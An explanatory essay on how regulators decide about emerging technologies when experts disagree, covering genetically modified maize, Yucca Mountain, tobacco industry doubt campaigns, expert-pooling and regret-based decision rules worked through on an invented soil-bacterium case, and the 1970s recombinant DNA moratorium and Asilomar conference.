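# Governing emerging technologies when experts do not agree: why deliberation stalls and which decision procedures get past it

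## What expert disagreement is and what waiting costs

Governing an emerging technology means deciding who may develop, sell or use it, and on what conditions, while its effects are still partly unknown. Legislatures, regulators, treaty conferences and companies all make such decisions. Nearly all of them rely on experts, since few ministers can judge for themselves whether a reactor is safe or whether a new gene will spread beyond the field. The experts often disagree. The deciding body then sometimes waits for them to agree, occasionally for decades, and sometimes finds a way to act without their agreement.

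### Five things experts disagree about

Experts have disagreed about genetically modified maize in at least five ways. In 2001 the microbial ecologist Ignacio Chapela and his graduate student David Quist reported in *Nature* that genes from modified maize had entered native varieties in Mexico, where the government had banned the modified crop. In *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, the policy scholar Sarewitz (2004) describes the fight that followed.

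Some of the disagreement was factual. Critics questioned whether the foreign genes were there and whether Quist and Chapela's laboratory test could show it. They regarded the test as a preliminary screen that needed a more reliable test to follow it. Research is most likely to settle disagreements of this kind, because another team can run the better test.

Scientists also disagreed about models, meaning their understanding of how the facts fit together. The paper's fiercest critics engineered individual plant varieties, while its defenders studied ecosystems. A geneticist tends to see an inserted gene as a controlled trait, while an ecologist is more likely to see it as uncontrolled in a system that nobody can fully predict. Wayne Parrott, a crop geneticist, called the paper worthless because its methods were inadequate. Allison Snow, who studies how genes move between plant populations,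 acknowledged the flaws but thought the first half was well supported.

Values are a separate source of disagreement. In surveys that Sarewitz cites, most people in many European countries said they would refuse genetically modified food even if it were safe, environmentally friendly and cheaper. Safety studies could not change their minds, because they were objecting to something other than safety.

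Whoever frames the question also chooses which scientists count as the experts. Modified maize, for example, can be treated as a question of food production, human health, economic development, plant diversity or even cooking.

The last issue is who bears the burden of proof. Under World Trade Organization rules, a country may restrict imports of genetically modified food only on the basis of a scientific risk assessment, so the country that wants the restriction has to produce the evidence. Stronger versions of the precautionary principle would instead require the seller to produce evidence that the food is safe. When the evidence is thin, the trade rules therefore allow the imports, while the stronger precautionary rules would block them.

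### Votes, defaults and the two errors

"Consensus" has two meanings that are easily confused. Scientific consensus is broad agreement among the relevant experts on a question of fact. Under a consensus rule, a proposal passes only if no participant formally objects. Fifty governments can therefore accept the same science and still adopt nothing because one delegation objects for reasons of trade or military advantage. They can also adopt a measure while scientists still disagree, if no government objects strongly enough to block it.

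Every decision procedure has a default outcome, which applies if the body takes no decision. When a regulator is deadlocked, a product stays on sale if the law allows sales until the regulator forbids them, and stays off the market if the law requires a licence first. Anyone who prefers the default can therefore get it by prolonging the argument.

Sarewitz uses the American presidential election of 2000 to make a point about experts, but it also illustrates defaults. In Florida the certified margin was 537 votes, and the count had left out more than 175,000 ballots that seemed to carry no vote or too many. A newspaper later recounted those ballots and found that either candidate could have won, depending on the criteria for a valid ballot. The Supreme Court ended the dispute after 36 days by overturning a ruling that would have allowed more recounts. The state's certified tally therefore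 stood, and the candidate ahead in it became president. Sarewitz doubts that a panel of statisticians and engineers could have settled the dispute as quickly or with as much public acceptance.

A decision about a risky technology can go wrong by restricting something safe or by permitting something harmful. Delaying the decision risks the first error if the technology is restricted by default, and the second if it is permitted by default.

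The two errors also affect different people. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, points out that an innovation's benefits tend to be concrete, immediate and received by identifiable parties, while its harms tend to be diffuse, delayed and shared. A firm knows what it lost when a regulator blocked its product, but people who will fall ill in twenty years do not yet know that they will. One would expect this difference to favour permission, and perhaps it usually does.

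When people dread a technology, they can overlook the risk of rejecting it. The Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 killed roughly 35 people at the time, and projections add about 4,000 early deaths from cancer. *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares this toll with an estimated 13,200 deaths from the pollution of American coal plants in 2010 alone, more than three times as many. The comparison counts only deaths, not abandoned towns and farmland, but a country that burns coal instead of building reactors is still accepting a risk.

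### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for the effects to show has a price of its own. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, set out the problem in 1980. While a technology is young, its designs keep changing and few people use it, so nobody knows its effects well enough to say what rules it needs. Once the effects are plain, companies, workers and customers have built their affairs around the technology and will fight to keep it as it is. (Writers on AI policy discuss a close relative under the name "evidence dilemma".)

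Regulators have managed to control some technologies, which would be impossible if the dilemma were literally true. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of cases and finds that regulators have done well where a new technology causes harm in a way that is already understood. For example, chemists understand exhaust gases even when the engine producing them is new. Even then, the rules tend to arrive late. Countries put millions of polluting cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards. Late regulation works only if the damage builds gradually and nature can recover from it.

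Regulators have managed the risks of nuclear plants and airliners fairly well, even though the worst failures are rare and hard to calculate. The risk is concentrated in relatively few places, competent organisations run the plants and aircraft, and engineers can build in several layers of protection. Regulators have had much more trouble when the harm comes through a new mechanism, when it depends on how people respond to the technology, or when the "technology" is a broad and loosely defined set of capabilities.

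Collingridge advised innovating in small steps and keeping designs flexible, so that mistakes are found early and are easy to correct. This advice is sensible for a product that can be recalled, but less useful for one whose first serious failure would be irreversible.

### Can more research make a dispute worse?

The usual response to expert disagreement is to pay for more research and wait for the results. Sarewitz argues that this often makes the dispute worse, even when the research is good. He thinks nature is complicated enough for research to turn up far more facts than any single account can use, so each side can build a respectable case from its own selection. He calls this an "excess of objectivity". Disciplinary training adds to the dispute because it affects what scientists notice and worry about. When the stakes rise, more institutions join in with their own methods, so the stated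 uncertainty grows.

His most detailed case is Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed storage site for America's high-level nuclear waste. Its safety depended partly on how fast water seeps through the rock. Early field studies in the 1980s suggested 4 to 10 millimetres a year. Later work lowered this to between 0.1 and 1 millimetre, which was low enough to meet the safety standard, and that estimate held for about twelve years. Then outside reviewers pushed the Department of Energy to dig a tunnel and sample the rock. The water there, 300 metres down, contained isotopes from atmospheric bomb tests, so it had seeped down in less than fifty years. Seven outside experts now put the range at 1 to 30 millimetres. Attempts to repeat the isotope measurements gave inconsistent results, and after twenty years of study the uncertainty was larger than at the start.

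This can also be read as a case in which the science improved even though the politics did not. The narrow range came from research that the department sponsored while it wanted the project to go ahead, and it was probably wrong. Outside scrutiny replaced it with a wide range that may well contain the true value. A decision came in 2002, but it owed little to the research. President Bush signed a resolution of Congress that let the department apply for a licence, which Sarewitz attributes to Republican control of national politics.

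Climate research is weaker evidence that research can intensify a controversy. *The Trouble With Climate Science* (2010) observes that after twenty years and $25 billion of government-sponsored research, the American controversy was more bitter than ever. But it also mentions a failed summit, partisanship in Congress and errors in an official report, any of which could have made the controversy more bitter on its own.

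Some expert disputes were resolved. The surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and a study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed the link in 1950. By 1964 the US Surgeon General was publicising the hazards nationwide. Sarewitz names damage to the ozone layer as the most obvious counter-example to his argument. But he adds that a single group of chemicals caused the damage, that diplomats were receptive before the science was settled, and that industry had found substitutes.

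These cases suggest where his argument applies. Everyone agreed that lung cancer was bad, and the question was narrowly about cause and effect, so evidence could answer it. Evidence could also show whether modified genes had spread in Mexico, but not what kind of farming Europeans ought to want. Sarewitz also drew his main cases from controversies that were still unresolved when he wrote, and disputes that research settles early rarely become famous enough to be included in such a sample.

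His remedy is to argue about values first and commission research afterwards. He also suggests a "quiet period" in which anyone making a scientific claim in public debate would have to declare their values and interests along with it. A legislature seems unlikely to enforce that, but the idea behind it is more practical, because a politician who can no longer claim to be waiting for the next study has to defend inaction as a choice.

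### Manufactured doubt

Unlike sincere disagreement, manufactured doubt is the deliberate misrepresentation of what people know, or could know, to serve an interest, usually by making settled findings look unsettled. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway made the practice widely known in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), with tobacco as their model case. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* follows them in treating the cigarette companies' methods as a playbook that other industries later adopted.

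The campaign began soon after the 1950 findings. In 1954 the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies and John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that Hill had convinced the companies that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. They would create a controversy among scientists by funding research and amplifying the sceptics. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* quotes the line "Doubt is our product" from a 1969 document by the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson.

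The tobacco industry also attacked the standard of proof. In a study publicised by UCSF (2001), Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz found that the industry had promoted a proposal that would have revoked official conclusions about the danger of second-hand smoke. The historian Robert Proctor told Medical Xpress (*Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says*, 2007) that in the lawsuits of the 2000s the companies instead argued that everyone had always known smoking was bad, so smokers had only themselves to blame.

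An outsider has trouble spotting the campaign because it looks so much like ordinary science. Real research always leaves questions open, and someone can build a misleading case entirely from true statements about them. The campaign differed from ordinary science in its purpose, which was documented in the companies' internal papers. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduced the first studies of those papers, 41 years after the committee's founding. The papers came from an anonymous source, from Congress and from a former tobacco executive. One of the studies, *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), examined industry lawyers' role in selecting scientific projects.

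Fair procedures can make the problem worse. When the US Institute of Medicine convened a committee on tobacco products, it invited tobacco companies to share information because it wanted to hear from all stakeholders. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* concludes that this presented the industry and the health researchers as two legitimate sides that needed a mediator.

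Suspicion can also go too far. In the maize dispute, each camp accused the other of serving paymasters, but Sarewitz thinks both could have been sincere. Tobacco, though, shows the harm that too much trust can do. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* (Gannon, Bach and colleagues, 2023) puts tobacco deaths at over 8 million a year. Nobody can say exactly how many of those deaths earlier rules would have prevented.

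### How a layperson can compare experts

The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether someone who cannot judge the science can still have good reason to trust one expert over another. He proposed five kinds of evidence such a person could use and acknowledged that each has weaknesses.

A layperson watching two experts argue can't assess their technical premises, but may notice that one answers every objection and the other never does. This is an imperfect sign of who is right, because a well-coached witness can also reply quickly and smoothly.

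Credentials and ratings by other specialists also help, but they mainly show that the people who award them approve of the candidate's methods and basic beliefs. If a whole field shares a bias, its credentials will reflect that bias.

Counting heads is trickier than it looks. Suppose expert X would accept a claim H with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Her acceptance multiplies the odds in favour of H by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If Y is equally good and reaches his view independently, his agreement multiplies the odds by 4 again, which makes 16. If Y simply copies X, he would have agreed whether H was true or not, and the total stays at 4. Goldman's general condition for a second opinion to add anything is

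P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and H is true) > P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and H is false),

where the bar means "given that". In words, Y must be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. A hundred scientists who all rely on one laboratory may count for little more than the laboratory does.

Experts' interests are often easier to check. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap could have arisen without anyone lying. Checking interests does not help a reader choose between two experts when both have something to gain.

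He thinks track records may be the best evidence. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether the prediction was right. Nobody can yet check predictions about a new technology this way, because the outcomes are still in the future.

A dispute from 1954 shows both the use and the limits of these tests. An American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped fallout on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat outside the announced danger zone. *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer* (Waldman, 2026) recounts that American physicians expected the crew to recover within a month and that Japanese physicians doubted it. Both groups had credentials. A layperson could have noticed that the American government was judging the harm from its own bomb, which was a reason for caution about its experts, though Japan had interests of its own.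 There was no track record to check until September, when the first crew member died.

These tests work even less well against manufactured doubt, because a sponsor can pay for much of what they measure, such as polished arguments, extra voices and scientists with good degrees. The other two tests look at experts' interests, which a sponsor can try to hide, and their track records, which take time to establish. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that assessing the experts will not reliably lead laypeople to better-justified judgements. Goldman is more optimistic, but claimed only that the tests sometimes work. A minister who has tried all five may well still face two believable experts with different answers, and a default that takes effect if she does nothing.

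## Choosing when experts give different probabilities: a worked example

Suppose a company has engineered a soil bacterium that feeds nitrogen to wheat, and a regulator has to decide whether farmers may use it. She can allow a full release, allow a staged release that starts in one small region, or ban the bacterium. A full release is worth +10 if all goes well and −1,000 if the bacterium ruins soils. A staged release is worth +6 if all goes well and −100 if the bacterium ruins soils, because the damage stays inside the region. A ban is worth 0, because it changes nothing. The case and its numbers are invented, and the units could be money or any other measure of good and harm.

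A calm group of experts puts the chance of disaster at 0.1%, and a worried group puts it at 10%. The regulator has compared their arguments, credentials and interests, and still can't tell which group to believe.

She can calculate each option's expected value for each group by multiplying every payoff by the probability that group gives it and adding the results. For the calm group, a full release has an expected value of 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99.

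| Option | All goes well | Disaster | Expected value, calm group | Expected value, worried group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | +10 | −1,000 | 8.99 | −91 |
| Staged release | +6 | −100 | 5.89 | −4.6 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The calm group would release the bacterium fully and the worried group would ban it. Both groups' second choice is staged release.

### Averaging the experts

One response is opinion pooling, which uses a formula to combine the experts' probabilities into one. According to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021), the two most studied formulas are linear and logarithmic pooling.

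Linear pooling averages the experts' probabilities. With equal weights, the chance of disaster is (0.1% + 10%) / 2 = 5.05%. At that probability, a staged release is worth 0.65, a full release about −41 and a ban 0, so the staged release is the best option by a small margin.

The case for averaging is weaker than its popularity suggests. Roussos (2020), in the philosophy thesis *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty*, rejects most of the usual arguments for it, though he cautiously recommends linear pooling. One argument he accepts is arithmetical. If the regulator tossed a coin to choose one group's figure, she would be right half the time and wrong by 9.9 percentage points the other half, so her average squared error would be about 49. Averaging the two figures would make her wrong by 4.95 points whichever group is right, for a squared error of only 24.5. This advantage depends on squaring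 the errors, which penalises large ones heavily. Without squaring, the average error is 4.95 points for both methods. Averaging is also not guaranteed to do better if the regulator has a better way to choose an expert than tossing a coin.

The other argument is that averaging has worked. Roussos cites a review of 30 comparisons in which equally weighted averages had, on average, 12.5% less error than a randomly chosen forecast. This is decent evidence for averaging forecasts that can be checked later, but it is less clear that the result carries over to a disaster that has never happened.

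Averaging can also give a badly wrong answer when the experts have different evidence. In an example Roussos borrows from the philosopher Richard Bradley, one person has observed that A is true, another has observed that B is true, and each gives a 30% chance that both are true. Once they tell each other what they have seen, both should be certain that A and B are true. But any weighted average of their original estimates is still 30%. Similarly, if one team had found that the bacterium survives frost, and another that it crowds out native species, the danger might exceed both teams' estimates and any average of them. The regulator should therefore get the experts to share their evidence before she averages their estimates.

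Logarithmic pooling, as *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes it, averages the experts' log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the calm group's odds of disaster are 1 to 999 and the worried group's are 1 to 9. The natural logarithms of these odds are −6.91 and −2.20. Their average is −4.55, which corresponds to odds of about 1 to 95, or a probability of 1.04%. A staged release is then worth 4.89, a full release −0.54 and a ban 0, so the staged release is again the best option, this time by a comfortable margin.

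The two formulas differ mainly in how they treat very small probabilities. If the calm group had said one in a million, the linear average would have moved only from 5.05% to 5.00%, but the logarithmic average would have dropped from 1.04% to about 0.03%, low enough to favour a full release. This sensitivity is useful if the calm experts can tell a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk, but dangerous if they are only expressing confidence. A single expert who says the chance is zero brings the logarithmic average to zero, whatever everyone else thinks. Still, *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* reports that logarithmic averaging has performed very well on real-world data.

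*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes two consistency tests, and each formula fails one of them.

The first test is whether the pooled probability depends on whether new evidence arrives before or after pooling. Suppose both groups consider a new laboratory result ten times as likely if a disaster is coming as if it is not. If each group updates its own figure first, the calm group moves to 1% and the worried group to 53%, and the linear average is 27%. If the regulator instead averages the original figures and then updates that average, she gets 35%. Logarithmic pooling gives 9.5% in either order.

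Linear pooling does better on the second test, which is whether the result depends on how finely the experts divide up the outcomes. Suppose they split "disaster" into damage to soils and damage to rivers. The calm group gives each a 0.05% chance, and the worried group gives 9.9% to soils and 0.1% to rivers. Neither group's total has changed, so the linear average is still 5.05%, but the logarithmic result falls from 1.04% to 0.81%.

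No formula can pass both tests. Some statisticians reply that this doesn't matter, because a pooled probability is nobody's actual belief and need not behave like one. That seems fair if the number only summarizes the panel's views. The problem matters more to a regulator who has to act on the number, since she could get a different answer by asking the same experts in a different order.

Experts can also exaggerate. The worried group wants a ban, and under linear pooling with equal weights it can get one by reporting 11.3% instead of 10%. Under logarithmic pooling it would have to report more than 78%, but the calm group could get its full release by reporting one in 6,000 instead of one in 1,000. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains the standard defence, a proper scoring rule, which pays experts according to what happens, so that they expect to earn the most by reporting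 what they believe. One such rule scores an expert by the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome, so a confident mistake greatly reduces her payment. But if the regulator bans the bacterium, nobody will find out what a release would have done, so the forecasts can't be scored. Weighting experts by past accuracy runs into a similar problem when the technology is new.

### Maximin and minimax regret

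Because the experts disagree about the probabilities, the regulator might prefer a rule that doesn't use them. One such rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are −1,000 for a full release, −100 for a staged release and 0 for a ban, so a regulator using maximin would choose the ban.

Maximin is reasonable when the worst outcome would be unbearable and the benefit given up is small. But it would require the regulator to ban the bacterium even if both groups agreed that the chance of disaster was one in a billion. Philosophers have raised the same objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle. The result also depends on the assumption that a ban is safe. If harvests might fail without the bacterium, at a cost of 2,000, the ban would have the worst possible outcome, and a regulator using maximin would choose the staged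 release instead. A country that rejects nuclear reactors and burns coal instead faces a similar problem.

Minimax regret is less strict. An option's regret is how much less it delivers than the best available option would have. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the calm group is right, the best choice is a full release, worth 8.99, so a ban has a regret of 8.99. If the worried group is right, the best choice is a ban, and a full release has a regret of 91.

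| Option | Regret if the calm group is right | Regret if the worried group is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 91 | 91 |
| Staged release | 3.1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Ban | 8.99 | 0 | 8.99 |

The staged release has the smallest maximum, 4.6. The regulator used both groups' probabilities without having to say how likely either group is to be right.

Her result depends on calculating regret from the groups' expected values. If she uses the raw outcomes instead, the largest regrets are 1,000 for a full release, 100 for a staged release and 10 for a ban, so the same rule leads her to choose the ban. Only the expected values reflect that even the worried group thinks a disaster is unlikely.

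The rule has other faults, several of which the mathematician Leonard Savage described when he set it out around 1950. Lempert, Popper and Bankes list them in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a study for RAND, an American policy research institute. A view counts the same whether one person holds it or a thousand do, so the regulator would get the same answer if the worried group were a single expert. Participants can change the result by misstating their beliefs. Unlikely catastrophes can also have too much influence. In the example, a single expert who claimed a 15% chance of disaster would raise the largest regret of the staged release to 9.9, more than the ban's 8.99, and the rule would require the regulator to ban the bacterium.

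### Settling the choice without settling the dispute

Linear pooling, logarithmic pooling and minimax regret over the groups' views all gave the staged release. The regulator can check how far this agreement extends by leaving the weights open. If she gives the worried group a weight of *w* and the calm group the rest, the average chance of disaster is

p = 0.001 + 0.099*w*.

The staged release has an expected value of 6 − 106p, and the full release has 10 − 1,010p. The staged release beats the full release when p is above 0.44% and beats the ban when p is below 5.66%. It therefore has the highest expected value as long as the worried group gets between about 3.5% and 56% of the weight.

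This range is wide enough that an official who gives the worried group a one-in-ten chance of being right should make the same choice as a colleague who gives it an even chance. They can approve the staged release without first settling their disagreement about the bacterium.

This is the idea behind robust decision making: choosing an option that does acceptably well under every expert view taken seriously, even if another option would be best under one of them. The RAND study developed it for "deep uncertainty", where the parties don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. If an analysis does use probabilities, the study recommends asking how different they would have to be to change the conclusion. For the bacterium, the conclusion would change at 3.5% and 56%.

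A real analysis has far more than two views to compare. Analysts use a computer model to generate many plausible futures and calculate each option's regret in each one. They look for an option whose regret stays small in almost all of them, and repeat the exercise using different people's values. Then they have the computer search for futures in which that option fails. If it finds some, they change the option or explain to the decision-makers what they would be betting on by choosing it. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, says the computing is meant to improve decisions rather than predictions.

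The RAND study tried the method on economic growth and the environment over the coming century. The strategy that held up best set environmental milestones for the next ten years and adjusted policy annually to reach them, as long as the costs stayed within limits. It did well across a wide range of futures and under four sets of values. The analysts then asked people standing in for the interested parties to invent surprises, and tested the strategy against those too. The study was a demonstration and made no specific policy recommendations.

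Changing the order of work also changes what people argue about. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, a World Bank paper by Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014), contrasts two procedures. In the usual one, everyone must agree on the assumptions before anyone compares the options. This procedure is prone to gridlock, because people can see which assumptions lead to the option they dislike and will fight them. The alternative is to compare the options under many assumptions and seek agreement only on the decision.

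The example is a system to protect New Orleans from the strongest hurricanes, which would cost about $20 billion. Under standard assumptions, the expected benefit is $1.3 billion or $6 billion, depending on how heavily the analyst discounts the future, so the system would cost more than it is worth. But if climate change and sinking land make such floods five times as likely, and the analyst counts losses that insurers leave out, the benefit could reach $46 billion. Side effects, such as people moving into the protected area, could double or halve the benefit, so the full range is $0.6 billion to $92 billion. An official who waited for agreement on all these figures would probably not have decided yet.

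Robust decision making can protect only against possibilities that somebody has put into the analysis. If the true chance of disaster is 30%, the staged release is worth about −26, and neither group in the example would have warned the regulator. Experts tend to draw their ranges too narrowly. Kalra and colleagues report that when American economists gave ranges for the next year's economic growth that should have been right 90% of the time, the actual figure fell outside them in six of 18 years. The RAND study therefore recommends including a few impossible futures rather than leaving out a possible one.

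The study also acknowledges that the method suits cautious people better than gamblers. An entrepreneur looking for a chance at a huge gain would have little interest in an option that does tolerably in every case.

For the bacterium, though, the main weakness is the assumption that staging limits the damage. Suppose the wind carries the bacterium out of the first region, so that a disaster scores −1,000 even under a staged release. The staged release is then never better than the full release, because it scores lower if all goes well and the same if it doesn't. With equal weights on the two groups, the full release is worth about −41, the staged release about −45 and the ban 0, so the regulator should ban the bacterium. The ban is the best choice whenever the weight on the worried group is above about 9%, and the full release is best below that. Since no middle option remains that both groups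 would accept, she has to decide how far to believe each of them.

With equal weights and linear pooling, a staged release beats a ban only if the regulator is at least 98.6% sure that staging would contain the damage. Logarithmic pooling lowers that threshold to 48%. The choice of formula made no difference when staging was certain to work, but it matters a great deal once staging might fail. The regulator also now knows to ask the experts whether the bacterium can escape from a region, which may be easier to test than whether it would ruin the country's soils.

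### What a study would be worth

The regulator could also wait. Suppose a study could establish for certain which group is right, and she gives the two groups equal weight beforehand. She would allow a full release, worth 8.99, if the calm group proved right, and impose a ban, worth 0, if the worried group did. Deciding after the study is therefore worth 4.50 on average, compared with 0.65 for a staged release now. This makes the study worth at most 4.50 − 0.65 = 3.85, so waiting is better only if the price of the research and the harvests lost in the meantime total less than that.

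This ceiling hardly depends on the weights. The perfect study is worth between 3.1 and 3.9 whenever the weights make the staged release the best immediate choice. If staging could not contain a disaster, the study would be worth 4.50, because the regulator would have no good compromise to fall back on. Neither group of experts needs the study to settle its own view, because each is already sure of its estimate. Each would fund research only to convince the other group or the regulator.

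Real studies are sometimes wrong. If the study identified the right group only 80% of the time, it would be worth about 1.25. If it were right less than about 56% of the time, it would be worth nothing, because the regulator would choose the staged release whatever the result. A useful test of any proposal to wait for more research is whether someone can say which result would change the decision.

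There may also be no such study. Twenty years of research at Yucca Mountain did not produce one. A staged trial release wouldn't help the regulator much either, because both groups expect it to go well. The calm group gives that a probability of 99.9%, and the other group gives it 90%. A good result would raise her confidence in the calm group only from 50% to 52.6%. Thirty independent releases without a disaster would favour the calm group by about 23 to 1, but the first user of a new technology doesn't have thirty earlier releases to look at.

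Economists extend this calculation to choices that keep later choices open. A real option is the ability, without the obligation, to take a further step later at a known cost. Kalra and colleagues give the adjusted value of a project as

expected value + value of the options it creates − value of the options it destroys.

A full release of the bacterium might make it impossible to ever get rid of it, which counts against releasing it fully even if all seems well at first. In Campeche, Mexico, an analysis found that a high sea wall would not be worth building for several decades. Planting and maintaining a mangrove forest allowed the authorities to put off the wall until they needed it.

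Planners for the Thames Estuary, where 1.25 million people live on the floodplain, used a similar approach. They put together several packages of flood defences and picked the best one for the most likely rise in sea level. They also worked out the sea levels at which a different package might be better, and arranged to measure the water level and review the plan every five to ten years. If the sea rises faster than expected, they can make the next decision earlier.

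Someone still has to value the options, which requires probabilities. The 3.85 figure for the perfect study came from giving each group equal weight. Kalra and colleagues warn that a real-options calculation can run into the same gridlock as an ordinary cost-benefit analysis when the parties can't agree on any probabilities.

### Majorities that contradict each other

Many expert panels vote yes or no instead of reporting probabilities, which creates a new difficulty. Suppose the regulator is now considering whether to require a strip of bare land around every field treated with the bacterium. Her three advisers agree that she should require the strip if and only if the bacterium can spread to neighbouring land and a strip would stop it.

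| Expert | Can it spread? | Would a strip stop it? | Require the strip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert is logical, but the panel has found that the bacterium can spread and that a strip would stop it, and has still rejected the strip, each time by two votes to one.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. A majority of the judges can accept each point while a different majority finds him not liable. A group can even reject a conclusion unanimously when a majority accepts every point in its favor. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay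 rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Two of the three agree that the danger is serious, two that the guard would work, and two that they could bear the loss of pay. But each employee rejects one of the three points, so all three vote against the guard.

The trouble isn't confined to simple majorities. List and Pettit prove that no voting procedure can do all of the following:

- accept any combination of views, as long as each member's own views are logical;
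- count all members equally;
- decide every question by the same rule, looking only at the votes on that question;
- always produce a set of answers that is complete and logical.

A panel therefore has to give something up. It can vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, in which case the regulator requires the strip, or it can vote only on the conclusion, in which case she doesn't. If the members choose between these procedures after learning each other's views, they will in effect be choosing the result. They may not even agree on which claims are the premises, since one member may start from a claim that another treats as a conclusion.

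Giving one member the power to resolve contradictions would also work, but the members would no longer be equal. Alternatively, the members could talk until their views line up along a single scale, with supporters of each proposition on one side and opponents on the other. Majority voting then avoids contradictions for any odd number of members, because the middle member is in the majority on every question. List and Pettit are not sure that discussion reliably aligns people's views in this way.

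The remaining method is to require a larger majority. If a panel votes on *k* propositions and accepts only those with more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes, it will never contradict itself. The three advisers are voting on three propositions, so each proposition would need more than two-thirds of the votes, meaning all three. Ana, Ben and Carla agree only on how the questions fit together. Their panel would therefore report no finding on the bacterium or the strip, and farmers would do whatever the law already allowed.

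## Recombinant DNA, 1973–1980: temporary limits set by the worst case

In the early 1970s molecular biologists faced much the same problem as the regulator with her soil bacterium, except that they were deciding about their own work. They had learned to cut DNA from one species and splice it to DNA from another, making what biologists call recombinant DNA. They could then put it into a bacterium, which copied it whenever it divided. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut. As far as anyone knew, the technique had not made anyone ill, but nobody could calculate the chance that it would.

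### From a letter to a moratorium

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already put off one such experiment. In 1971 he planned to splice DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and put the hybrid into *E. coli*. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes about eighty people at a summer school in Sicily that year discussing the hazards of genetic engineering until midnight, after Berg had lectured on his work. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist on Long Island, telephoned Berg to object that *E. coli* lives in people. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed that part of the work. Donald Fredrickson wrote as an insider, having become director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of the research, in 1975.

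In June 1973, at a conference in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that made splicing DNA easy. Two worried researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to hold a discussion. On the last morning the participants took about half an hour to vote for a public letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. *Science* printed it in September, and the Academy asked Berg to lead a committee.

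The committee's reply, published in July 1974, asked scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that their strain did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The pause was to last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found a way to stop the molecules spreading. The committee also asked the NIH to appoint advisers to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

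The moratorium was voluntary, and not everyone welcomed it. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped his experiments and argued for wider restrictions, but the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson wrote to *Nature* to complain that the statement was pompous.

### Sorting experiments by conjectured hazard

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. They disagreed from the start. A panel on bacterial DNA proposed an elaborate set of restrictions. James Watson, who had signed the call for the moratorium, now wanted to lift it without these restrictions. Most members of a panel on animal viruses thought the existing rules for cancer viruses were nearly sufficient. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, dissented alone in a minority report, asking that work with animal viruses wait until safer hosts were available.

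The organizers did not try to settle who was right about the risk. In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), they acknowledged that participants' assessments might differ, but added that "few, if any, believe that this methodology is free from any risk". They then proposed a procedure:

1. Sort experiments by how dangerous the result might be, using conjecture where there was no evidence.
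2. Match each class to a level of containment, with stricter precautions for greater conjectured hazards.
3. Defer the few experiments that no existing laboratory could contain safely enough.
4. Start with strict standards and move experiments up or down as knowledge improved.

| Conjectured risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
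| Low | Joining DNA from cold-blooded animals to bacterial DNA | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes a mist |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or most animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that draws air inward, weakened hosts |
| High | Some work with disease-causing organisms | Air locks, showers, treated exhaust and waste, rigorously tested hosts |
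| Deferred | Copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying toxin genes, or growing more than 10 litres of organisms that could make a harmful product | None judged sufficient |

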